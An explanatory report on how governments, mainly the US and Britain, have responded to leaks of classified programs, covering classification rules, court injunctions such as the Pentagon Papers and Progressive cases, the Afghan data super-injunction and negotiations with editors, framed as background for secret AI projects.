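# Leaks of classified national-security programs and how governments responded

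## Secrecy, leaks and the possible government responses

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of secret government information to the press or the public by someone with access to it. In the United States, where most of the best-documented cases come from, leaks have exposed the decisions behind the Vietnam War, spying on American citizens by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the mass collection of telephone records by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In response to leaks, officials have gone to court to stop newspapers from publishing, asked editors to hold back stories, denied the reports, prosecuted sources and restricted access to the remaining secrets. Legislators have held inquiries and changed the law to either forbid or permit what the leaks exposed.

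People who expect governments to back secret artificial-intelligence projects study this record because it shows what officials, legislators and the public did when earlier secret programs came to light. Recent US policy gives them some grounds for that expectation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of June 2026, requires a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI models, though this falls short of a secret project. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a presidential memo of the same month calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard the most capable models from foreign adversaries.

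### Who decides what is secret

Presidents write most of the rules for protecting classified information. The military once set its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a legal survey written for members of Congress. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order, which binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and later presidents have set the standards the same way. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, for which Congress created separate rules in the Atomic Energy Act. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on how far Congress could go in taking over the rest, so that question remains unsettled.

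Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, is the basic text on classification, and the White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces it. The order sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, or scientific and technological matters related to national security. In cases of significant doubt, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level.

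The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to spare an agency embarrassment. The executive branch mostly enforces this ban itself. An employee who thinks information is improperly classified may challenge the classification and appeal to a panel, but the panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments and similar bodies, and the President can change its decisions. Judges may examine whether a document is properly classified when someone sues for it under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been wary of second-guessing the executive on national security.

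Most secrecy markings are copied from existing documents, without a fresh assessment of the harm disclosure could do. Staff who quote or summarise a classified document must carry its marking over to the new one, which is called derivative classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives the last government-wide count, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. The government stopped publishing the count because agencies' data were so poor. Readers can therefore infer rather little from a Secret marking about how much harm a leaked document's publication might do.

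Under the order, information stays classified even after a leak is published, which explains a good deal of odd official behaviour. The President can declassify information, but lawyers dispute whether he must follow any procedure. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that even presidential declassification must follow established procedures. In mid-2026, President Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who feared for cyber tools, foreign relationships and lives.

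### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

A person may read a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person needs that particular information for an authorised government task, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to every Top Secret file.

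More than 100 departments and agencies take part in the security clearance process, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog. Investigators look into an applicant's background, an agency judges the results, and checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* puts the number of cleared people at 5.1 million in 2013 and about 4.25 million in 2015. Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, published on a recruitment site, cites a more recent official count of roughly 3.7 million at the end of fiscal 2023, about a third of them at Top Secret. These totals are rough. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

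More than a million people are cleared for Top Secret information, so officials put the most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Intelligence agencies call theirs sensitive compartmented information. A special access program is a compartment for a particular weapon, operation or technique. Only the President and a few senior officials may create one, and the officials must ordinarily first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it. The number of people with access is meant to be "reasonably small".

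Giving fewer people access to a program leaves fewer who can leak it, but it also reduces oversight and leaves fewer who can object from within. For an extraordinarily sensitive program, an agency head may deny access to everyone in the office that polices classification except its director. Congress required 30 days' notice of new special access programs in a 2017 spending law, but when President Trump signed it, he reserved the right to act without giving notice.

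### Leaks and what resembles them

US law does not define a leak. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) uses the word for an intentional disclosure to the media or the public by a current or former insider, which is close to ordinary usage. Several other kinds of disclosure look much the same when reported in a newspaper.

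An authorised disclosure, or plant, is secret information given to the press with senior officials' approval, to serve the government's purposes. William Moorhead, a congressman who chaired a subcommittee on government information, complained in 1974 of an "obvious double standard": the government had used its full legal power against newspapers and their source over the Pentagon Papers, while top officials practised "instant declassification" of whatever they wanted released. The complaint resurfaced in 2012, when some members of Congress thought detailed stories about cyberattacks on Iran and the targeting of terrorists flattered President Obama. Congress then required officials who approve such a disclosure to tell the intelligence committees first. Those reports are apparently secret too, so an outsider who reads a story sourced to "a senior official" often cannot tell a plant from a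 leak. Any count of leaks drawn from press stories may therefore include plants.

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger in the public interest, through official channels or outside them, so it can overlap with leaking. The US government uses the term more narrowly. ODNI's *Introducing IC Whistleblowing*, a guide from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, treats whistleblowing as lawful only when the information goes to an authorised recipient, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) confirms that the legal protections do not cover someone who goes to the media. They also do not cover an employee who merely disagrees with a policy. The law may therefore not protect someone whom the public considers a whistleblower.

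Espionage differs from a leak in who receives the information. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who gave intelligence documents to the Soviet Union, wanted only Moscow to have them. A hack differs in who takes the information, because a hacker is an outsider who breaks in without ever having had authorised access. The theft of millions of background-check files from the US government's personnel office, which came to light in 2015, was a hack, even though the files contained information about people with security clearances.

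An insider who gives a whole archive to a website is harder to classify. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave military reports from two wars and about 250,000 diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents online. Manning had authorised access and meant the public to see the material, so this was a leak. It was only partly whistleblowing, because although some of the records concerned possible wrongdoing, many of the cables simply recorded what diplomats thought of foreign leaders, and no one could have read them all before passing them on.

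Bellia's concern in *WikiLeaks and the Institutional Framework for National Security Disclosures* is that a source can publish secrets without going through an editor. When the Supreme Court declined to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, several justices assumed that legal risk and professional ethics would lead a publisher to withhold dangerous material. A website may have neither constraint and may be beyond the reach of American courts. WikiLeaks was only a partial example, because established newspapers worked with the site at first and made their own selections. Still, foreign intelligence services could read whatever it posted, so an unfiltered archive could do harm similar to that of espionage even if the source never dealt with a spy.

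### The main episodes

Six American episodes supply most of the evidence on how governments respond.

| Date of exposure | Episode | What came out | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | Pentagon Papers | A classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam, at odds with what the public had heard | Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, through the *New York Times* and other papers |
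| December 1974 | CIA domestic spying | CIA surveillance of, and files on, antwar activists and other Americans | Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times*, from unnamed officials |
| December 2005 | Warrantless wiretapping | NSA interception, without court orders, of international calls and emails of people in the United States | James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times*, from unnamed officials |
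| 2010–2011 | Manning and WikiLeaks | Field reports from Afghanistan and Iraq, and US diplomatic cables | Chelsea Manning, through WikiLeaks and partner newspapers |
| June 2013 | Snowden | NSA collection of nearly all US call records, and of foreigners' communications from US internet companies | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, through the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* |
| April 2023 | Discord leak | Intelligence on the war in Ukraine and on other foreign governments | Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard, in an online chat group |

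The leakers had little in common. Ellsberg had worked on part of the 47-volume study he leaked. He began copying it in October 1969, as Susca recounts in *From the Pentagon Papers to Trump*, and gave it to a reporter in March 1971. Manning and Teixeira held junior posts but could reach material far from their daily work, which suggests that need-to-know rules were looser in practice than on paper. Teixeira seems to have been showing off to online friends rather than trying to inform anyone, so his leak hardly counts as whistleblowing.

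The leaks also differ in what they exposed, which affects how a government could respond. The stories of 1974, 2005 and 2013 revealed activities that an agency was running or had recently run, and a legislature can stop or regulate such activities. The Pentagon Papers were mainly a history. The Discord documents were mostly assessments of other countries and revealed no obvious program to abolish, so it would be unfair to count that episode as a failure of reform.

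### What a government can do after a leak

Some government responses target the story itself. A government can seek a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, or negotiate with editors over timing and detail. Once the story is out, officials can deny it or give a Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that requested records, or the program they concern, exist. The Defense Department similarly tells its staff neither to confirm nor to deny the accuracy of classified information that appears in the media.

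Other responses target the source or try to prevent future leaks. Prosecutors can charge the source, most often under the Espionage Act of 1917, which they use against both spies and people who give defence secrets to the press. Tightened secrecy means any measure that makes another disclosure harder without changing the exposed program, such as shorter access lists, new compartments, or closer monitoring of cleared staff and their computers.

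A leak can also prompt responses to the program itself. Outrage is the burst of public and political anger after a disclosure, seen in headlines, speeches and polls. It may push a government to act, but it places no limit on any agency and can fade in months. An investigation is an official inquiry into the exposed conduct by a legislature, a commission or an inspector general, with access to secret records. It is separate from the search for the leaker, even when both happen at once.

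Lasting reform is a change that limits what an agency may do, is enforced by someone outside it, and is still binding about ten years later. A new reporting requirement that leaves an agency's powers alone fails the first condition, and a director's promise to stop fails the second. A president's executive order may fail the third, because a later president can quickly replace it. A commission that Congress set up found in 1997 that, over fifty years, a new order on classification had followed almost every change of party in the White House, at times reversing the old policy. The ten-year mark is a convention, chosen because any president who handled the leak will have left office by then. It is therefore too early to judge whether the response to the Discord leak produced lasting reform.

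Legalisation is a legislative response that authorises an exposed practice, often with added conditions, instead of ending it. People disagree about whether this is a gain. A practice that once rested on a president's say-so may become subject to judicial oversight, a time limit and a duty to report to Congress, but it also gains a permanence and respectability that it lacked while it was secret. One statute can forbid one practice and authorise another, so the same law may count as both "reform" and "legalisation", depending on the practice in question.

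## Stopping publication by court order

A government that learns of a leak before publication can ask a court to block publication. This is called a prior restraint, and it usually takes the form of an injunction, a court order forbidding the publisher to release the material. An editor who defies an injunction is in contempt of court and can go to jail, whether or not the story would have done any harm.

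When a government prosecutes after publication, readers have already seen the story, and prosecutors must identify a statute that publishing it violated and persuade a jury. An injunction requires only one judge, who may have only a few hours to assess officials' predictions of harm. The public cannot check those predictions because it never sees the material. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers decision, Justice Thurgood Marshall conceded that officials might find a contempt order "more convenient" than a jury trial, but he did not think convenience justified an injunction.

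American judges distrusted prior restraint long before the Pentagon Papers case. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let courts shut a newspaper for being "malicious, scandalous and defamatory". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added in passing that a government at war might stop a newspaper from revealing when troopships would sail, or where its soldiers were and how many it had there. The remark was not binding, because the case concerned a scandal sheet rather than military information, but lawyers on both sides of later cases started from it. As far as Justice William Brennan could determine, the federal government had never asked a court to stop a newspaper from publishing information in the newspaper's possession until June 1971.

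### Eighteen days in June 1971

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned the Pentagon Papers in 1967. Their 47 volumes contained about 7,000 pages of narrative and documents, covering events up to 1968. They included descriptions of covert raids on North Vietnam that officials had kept from the public. *New York Times* staff studied them in secret for about three months. To stop publication, the government would have to show that material at least three years old could still cause harm.

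The *Times* published the first instalment on Sunday 13 June. On Monday the Justice Department sent a telegram asking the paper to stop, and it refused. On Tuesday, with a third instalment already on sale, Judge Murray Gurfein in New York ordered the paper to stop while he considered the case. The *Washington Post* had meanwhile obtained much of the study and began its own series on Friday 18 June, the day of Gurfein's hearing. The government sued the *Post* as well. Judge Gerhard Gesell declined to stop the paper, but overnight the appeals court in Washington temporarily restrained it and gave him until Monday afternoon to hold a fuller hearing.

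Gurfein ruled for the *Times* on Saturday 19 June. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to "communicate" defence documents to people not entitled to receive them, and he held that this did not cover printing them in a newspaper. An appeals judge kept the restraint in place. On Monday Gesell held his hearing and ruled for the *Post* the same day. Both appeals courts heard arguments on Tuesday and ruled on Wednesday 23 June. The Washington judges upheld Gesell. The New York judges told Gurfein to examine items that the government would specify and decide whether any posed a "grave and immediate danger" to the country's security. Neither newspaper could resume publishing the documents yet.

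The *Boston Globe* began publishing the Pentagon Papers on 22 June, and newspapers in Chicago, Los Angeles, St Louis and elsewhere followed. The government obtained court orders against the *Globe* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* but took no action against most of the others, and more than a dozen newspapers had printed some of the material by the end of the month. Justice William Douglas pointed out that numerous sets of the documents existed, apparently under nobody's control, and that the President had sent one to Congress.

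Some Supreme Court justices objected to how quickly the Court took up the dispute. According to Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent, the parties had less than a day's notice of the hearing, the *Times* record arrived at seven or eight o'clock the night before, and the briefs came in less than two hours before argument on Saturday 26 June. On Wednesday 30 June the Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In an unsigned opinion of three paragraphs, it stated that the government carries a "heavy burden" when it seeks a prior restraint, and that it had not met that burden.

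Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that no judge knew all the facts and that counsel on both sides had often been unable to answer factual questions. He blamed the *Times* for spending months on the documents and then expecting the courts to act within days. He thought the paper should have told the authorities that it had stolen documents in its possession, a duty that "rests on taxi drivers, Justices, and the New York Times". His complaint about haste was fair, and the judges plainly lacked information, but a slower trial would have kept the newspapers from publishing until it ended. Brennan thought even the temporary orders were unconstitutional, however useful judges found the extra time.

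### What each justice would have required

Each of the nine justices wrote a separate opinion, and the Court as a whole therefore never said what the government would have had to prove to block publication. The justices' tests ranged from an absolute ban on court orders against publication to near deference to the government.

| Justice | Vote | When a court could stop publication |
|---|---|---|
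| Black | For the newspapers | Never, where the publication is news |
| Douglas | For the newspapers | Never on the President's inherent authority; he left open what a declared war might change |
| Brennan | For the newspapers | On proof that publication must inevitably and immediately cause an event like the endangering of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart | For the newspapers | If disclosure will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people |
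| White | For the newspapers | Not on the evidence in this case, at least without a narrow statute allowing it |
| Marshall | For the newspapers | Not where Congress has declined to forbid the conduct |
| Burger | Against | He would not say until the *Times* trial had finished, with the restraints still in force |
| Harlan | Against | If the subject falls within foreign relations and the head of a department has personally found that disclosure would do irreparable harm |
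| Blackmun | Against | After weighing the press's broad right to print against the government's narrow right to prevent, under standards still to be developed |

Later courts and lawyers have tended to quote Potter Stewart's formula, which is very demanding. The word "surely" rules out a mere risk, and "direct" and "immediate" rule out most diplomatic harm, which tends to come slowly, as foreign officials become less willing to talk. Stewart voted against the government even though he was convinced it was right about some of the documents. Harlan would have had judges check only that the subject was a proper one and that the right official had considered it. They could not have reassessed the harm themselves, so a government that followed the procedure would rarely have lost.

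The absence of a statute mattered more than popular accounts of the case suggest. Byron White, whose opinion Stewart joined, rejected an injunction "at least in the absence of" explicit and limited authority from Congress. Marshall rested his whole opinion on the lack of such authority, refusing to let the executive obtain from judges a power that Congress had withheld. In 1917 Congress had refused to let the President ban the publication of defence information by proclamation, and in 1957 it had turned down a proposal to make any wilful disclosure of secret documents a crime. These three justices and the three dissenters, six of the nine, might have looked differently at a request that rested on a suitable law.

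White also warned the newspapers that they could still face prosecution. He was confident that publishing the most sensitive items would do "substantial damage to public interests", and he listed criminal statutes that might apply, including one that expressly forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. He wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak to justify an injunction. Stewart joined that opinion, and Burger and Harry Blackmun broadly endorsed the warning in dissent. So at least four justices thought that a newspaper might commit a crime by publishing material even if the courts could not block its publication. The government later prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, the source, but never the newspapers.

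In 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, set out his specific claims of harm in a sealed brief. Its eleven items included four volumes on secret peace contacts, references to CIA officers still active in Southeast Asia and to the NSA's work, and allied military plans for Laos. Justice Douglas read the list and dismissed it: "It is all history, not future events." Justice Blackmun read some of the documents and feared that publication would lead to soldiers' deaths and a longer war. Nobody has publicly linked a soldier's death to the publication, and in 1989 Griswold wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from it.

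His verdict carries weight because he had every reason to believe he had been right. But it covers less than it seems to, because Ellsberg had held back the four volumes on the peace contacts, which the government most wanted to protect, so the newspapers did not have them. The *Post* at first refused to tell the courts which documents it possessed, so the judges had to guess. Publishing most of the study did little visible harm, but that does not establish what would have happened if the newspapers had printed all eleven items.

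### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren heard a much stronger case for an injunction and granted one. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland maintained that everything in his article was already public. The editors wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons gave Americans a false sense of security.

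On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear, but the magazine declined. On 7 March its lawyer told the department that publication would go ahead unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day, and Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March.

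This time the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which authorised injunctions. White and Marshall had looked for such authority in 1971 and found none. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, together with certain data on nuclear materials, unless officials have removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike ordinary classified information, it needs no official finding that disclosure would do harm. On the government's reading, a private citizen could create Restricted Data by working from published physics. The government also argued that even public facts could become dangerous once a writer had selected and combined them.

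Warren worried that Morland's article might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He noted that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the United States first exploded one. He did not consider the article a construction manual, writing that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since the work takes a large industrial base and a team of gifted scientists. He saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

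He then compared the harm from two mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. If he wrongly let it publish, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which could not be undone. Because of this "disparity of risk", he held that the article fell within the exception in *Near*, as the modern equivalent of publishing troop movements in wartime.

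The weakness in Warren's reasoning, which would appeal to any judge facing an irreversible danger, is that he compared how bad each mistake would be but said little about how likely each was. In such a comparison, a very small chance of annihilation outweighs almost any interest in free speech, so an official who can describe a sufficiently terrible outcome would nearly always win. Stewart's test was meant to exclude such arguments. Warren claimed to satisfy it, and stated in his formal findings that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". Yet he wrote in his opinion only that the article "could possibly" help another country move faster.

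In his 1979 ruling against The Progressive, Judge Robert Warren oversimplified the Pentagon Papers case. He wrote that the government had offered no cogent reason for secrecy in 1971 beyond possible embarrassment, but Justices White and Stewart had both accepted that some of the documents would do real damage. The age of the Papers and the existence of a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, that covered The Progressive's article were better grounds for distinguishing the two cases.

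Warren did not want to issue the order. On 26 March, at the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the magazine to hold back, he offered both sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The Federation warned that other fields, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce discoveries that were too dangerous to publish but that the public needed to discuss. The offer failed, and Warren granted the injunction the same day.

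Within three months it emerged that officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which were then on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. The parties agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. Warren nevertheless refused to lift the injunction in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He reasoned that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain as a matter of law, and that newspaper articles touching on the same ideas were too vague to count. He thought it was "a matter of conjecture" whether any foreign government had read the reports.

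That may have been legally sound, but it undermined the prediction the injunction depended on. If foreign agents might already have copied the reports, it was hard to be sure that a magazine article would make a decisive difference.

No higher court ever settled the question. On 16 September 1979 a small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a long letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, set out much of the same material. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. The injunction had delayed one magazine by about six months, but it had also made the subject famous and given people like Hansen a reason to find the secret themselves. Nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen bomb sooner as a result, though outsiders would struggle to detect such help.

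### Britain, where the courts are more willing

Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and in the 1980s the government's usual argument for stopping publication was breach of confidence. It argued that intelligence officers owed the Crown a lifelong duty of silence, and that a newspaper that knowingly printed their disclosures shared in the breach. The best-known test of this argument was the litigation over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5 who had moved to Australia. Wright alleged that colleagues had plotted against a prime minister and that a former head of the service had been a Soviet agent.

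The British government sued in Australia to stop publication of *Spycatcher*. When the *Guardian* and the *Observer* reported some of the book's allegations in June 1986, English courts barred both papers from publishing more. A year later the book went on sale in the United States, where the government had no realistic hope of an injunction, and travellers legally brought copies back to Britain. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, still kept the restraint in place by three votes to two. British newspapers could not report the book's contents until October 1988, when the Law Lords refused a permanent injunction because worldwide publication had left no secret to protect. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the original restraint but held that Britain had violated free expression by maintaining it after the American edition appeared.

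A court order worked far better in 2023. An official at the Ministry of Defence had mistakenly sent out a dataset of Afghans seeking refuge in Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court Discharges Super Injunction Over MoD Data Leak Involving Afghan Nationals* (2025) dates the error to early 2022 and the ministry's discovery of the data on a Facebook page to August 2023. The release was an accident, so it falls outside the usual meaning of a leak, but the government could use the same response against a leaker. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Court Lifts super-injunction over Afghan data breach* (2025), the fear was that the Taliban would use the list to find and kill people.

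Two journalists learned of the breach and contacted the ministry, the first on 17 August and the second on 22 August (Brooker, 2025, *Afghan data breach super injunction ‘deeply disturbing’ for press freedom*). The ministry went to court, and Mr Justice Robin Knowles went further than it had asked by forbidding anyone to disclose that the injunction existed, which made it a super-injunction (New Law Journal, 2025). The order of 1 September 2023 applied "against the world", so it bound anyone who learned of it as well as the journalists involved, according to the press summary of the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025).

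The superinjunction lasted until 15 July 2025. While it was in force, ministers set up a secret scheme to bring affected Afghans to Britain. The Society of Editors' *Afghan data breach superinjunction an “extraordinary affront to open justice”, Society warns* (2025) puts the number of exposed applicants at 33,000 and the cost of the scheme in the billions of pounds. Members of Parliament can speak freely in the chamber whatever a court has ordered, but hardly any of them knew about the breach or the scheme, so Parliament could not question ministers about either, or about the cost.

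The journalists could contest the order only in secret. Special advocates represented the media for part of the case, according to Red Lion Chambers' *Landmark Super Injunction lifted* (2025). These are security-cleared lawyers who can see evidence that their own side may not. Mr Justice Martin Chamberlain, who took over the case, decided in May 2024 to end the restraint, but the Court of Appeal kept it in place. He lifted it after Paul Rimmer, a retired official, found in a review for the government that appearing in the dataset was unlikely by itself to make someone a Taliban target. The New Law Journal also quotes Chamberlain's view that the "sheer scale" of the decisions, in people and money, had made further secrecy unworkable.

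It is hard to say whether the order saved lives. In August 2023 the danger looked grave, and a short restraint while officials warned or moved people was easy to defend. If Rimmer was right, the danger was much smaller than the ministry had believed. The secrecy probably delayed that reassessment, because outside experts and elected critics could not challenge the ministry's estimate. The order also kept one of the largest secret spending decisions in recent British history out of public debate for nearly two years.

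### What an injunction can still do

Leakers can now copy an archive in seconds, and a court order cannot recall the copies. In 1971, White already doubted that an order could prevent much harm once so many unauthorised people had the documents. If a source posts files directly to a foreign website, there may be no publisher for a judge to restrain, which is the problem Bellia identified in WikiLeaks.

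The Afghan case shows that an injunction can still limit attention. The dataset was already online in 2023, and the order removed none of it but made the Taliban less likely to hear about the list and look for it. Such a delay is useful when the government can act in the meantime, for instance by evacuating people or changing a code. It helps much less with technical knowledge such as a weapon design or, on the same logic, the weights of an AI model, because a rival needs only one copy and the information stays useful.

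The super-injunction also lasted because few people knew about the breach, the journalists who did were within the jurisdiction of English courts, and publishing might have got people killed. *Spycatcher* had an American market and an author determined to publish it. Many people held copies of the Pentagon Papers, and plenty of editors were willing to publish them. A leak that exposes official wrongdoing will usually be more like those two, since the people who hold the evidence will think they have a duty to spread it.

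A government also needs to know about a story before it appears. The Energy Department had Morland's article because the magazine sent it for checking, and the Ministry of Defence could act in time because two reporters had asked it about the breach. Officials who respond to such inquiries by seeking an injunction give other reporters a reason not to contact them before publishing. The *New York Times* gave no warning in 1971 and had published three instalments before a judge stopped it.

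## Negotiating with editors before publication

When American officials learn of a coming story, they ask the editor to hold it and seldom go to court. The talks usually begin when a reporter with a draft calls an agency for comment. A senior official then calls back to describe the harm the story would do: an officer in the field might die, a target might stop using a telephone, or an allied government might withdraw its help. The editors can publish the whole story, cut some details, delay it, or drop it.

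Newspapers have developed their own rules for these talks. *Anatomy of a Secret* (Greenway, 2012), which draws on interviews with many of the participants, quotes a 2006 article in which Bill Keller of the *New York Times* and Dean Baquet of the *Los Angeles Times* described their rules. They gave officials a chance to comment on every story about a classified program. If officials claimed a danger to national security, the papers held the story and listened, often off the record. Joseph Lelyveld, Keller's predecessor, would consider a request only from the head of an agency, which he thought weeded out trivial complaints.

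Officials who negotiate with editors can delay a story, or have a name or technique removed, without a public fight over press freedom. Editors may learn of a danger they had missed, and they often get proof that the story is true. In 2003 James Risen of the *New York Times* had a story about a botched CIA plan to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran. In The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018), he recalls that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told him at the White House to destroy his notes. George Tenet, the CIA director, was also there, and he confirmed the story and added details when Risen questioned him. The paper never ran the story, and Risen eventually published it in a book.

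Editors can rarely check officials' claims of harm, because the evidence is secret and the people who hold it may be the ones the story would embarrass. Ben Bradlee of the *Washington Post* said in Time's 1975 article *Show and Tell?* that an editor has to weigh the government's warning against "the conviction that you're being conned". Philip Heymann, a former deputy attorney general, suggested to Greenway that a third party, perhaps a judge, might settle the hardest cases. Keller thought editors could not hand over the decision. Without a third party, the decision depends largely on whether the editor believes the official.

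About a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Tenet asked Risen not to report that CIA officers had gone to Afghanistan to seek help against Osama bin Laden, because the story would endanger them. Risen agreed. Later inquiries found that the CIA's pursuit of bin Laden had been half-hearted, and Risen wondered whether publishing the story might have forced officials to take it more seriously. He became much less willing to hold stories after that.

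### The Bay of Pigs story of 1961

The best-known case of a newspaper yielding to a president probably did not happen the way people usually tell it. In early April 1961 Tad Szulc of the *New York Times* learned in Miami that the CIA was training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba. Editors planned a four-column headline, but on 7 April the story ran at the top of the front page under a single-column headline. It did not name the CIA or include Szulc's assertion that the invasion was imminent. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs ten days later, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

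According to The Nation's *Suppressing News*, President Kennedy called the publisher of *The New York Times* in 1961 and demanded that the paper play down its story on the coming Bay of Pigs invasion. The historian W. Joseph Campbell rejects this account in The Conversation. White House logs record no calls to senior *Times* executives on 6 April, the day editors prepared the story, and Kennedy spent the late afternoon on a yacht with the British prime minister. Campbell considers the cuts ordinary editing. In his account, editors removed the word "imminent" because it was a prediction, and references to the CIA because Turner Catledge, the managing editor, doubted that the paper could document the agency's role.

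Aldrich (2015), in *American Journalism and the Landscape of Secrecy*, agrees that Kennedy probably made no call but doubts that the editors ignored national security. James Reston, the paper's senior man in Washington, later wrote that reporting the exiles' mobilisation was very different from telling Castro the timing. His argument was about harm, even if Catledge's concern was verification. Szulc also claimed to have refused a request from Allen Dulles, the CIA director, not to publish. Aldrich suspects that people confused the episode with one at the *New Republic*, whose editor took a similar article to Kennedy and dropped it at his request.

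Kennedy later told Catledge that fuller coverage would have saved the government from "a colossal mistake". Critics of press restraint have quoted him ever since, but the remark is weak evidence for their view. As the Boston broadcaster GBH (2016) recounts, Kennedy had been furious about how much the paper did print, and his later remark may have been flattery. Reston thought the operation had gone too far for any article to stop it.

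### A submarine story held until March 1975

In the summer of 1974 the CIA used the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* had heard the operation's supposed code name in 1973, and by early 1974 William Colby, the CIA director, was urging the paper not to pursue it. Hersh had few details at that point, so the paper gave up little by waiting.

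The *Los Angeles Times* published the first report in February 1975, a garbled account that placed the submarine in the wrong ocean. Colby had already appealed by telephone to the head of the paper's parent company, without success, according to *Project Azorian*, a collection of declassified records (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010). A CIA official did persuade the editor to move the story from the front page to page 18 in later editions. Colby then got *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *Washington Post*, the *Washington Star*, NBC and ABC to promise not to report the story. He argued that Moscow still had not noticed the operation, according to Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch*. The CIA's history confirms that the ship was preparing for a second mission.

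The *Harvard Crimson* reported that Colby told each organisation which others he had "locked up". This let editors wait without much fear that a rival would publish first, but the arrangement ended when the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March. The *New York Times* printed Hersh's full account the next day. In 2010 the *Times* similarly held the news that Pakistan had captured a senior Taliban commander, Mullah Baradar. Keller told WNYC that the White House dropped its request for a delay after more than a week, once local reporters had heard of the capture.

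*Time*, which had itself withheld the story, judged that editors had been right to keep the submarine secret. Tom Wicker, a *New York Times* columnist, saw no reason to have delayed the story. The editors had a reasonable case, because the CIA was spying on a foreign power, which was its job, and the operation was still under way. *Time* contrasted the operation with domestic spying, which was clearly illegal and which editors had exposed with few qualms. The CIA's refusal to discuss the ship after the story broke gave the Glomar response its name.

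### The wiretapping story, 2004–2005

Legality was much harder to judge when Risen and his colleague Eric Lichtblau learned of the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. They had a draft by autumn 2004. Risen telephoned Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and read him the opening paragraphs. He heard Hayden gasp, then insist that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective.

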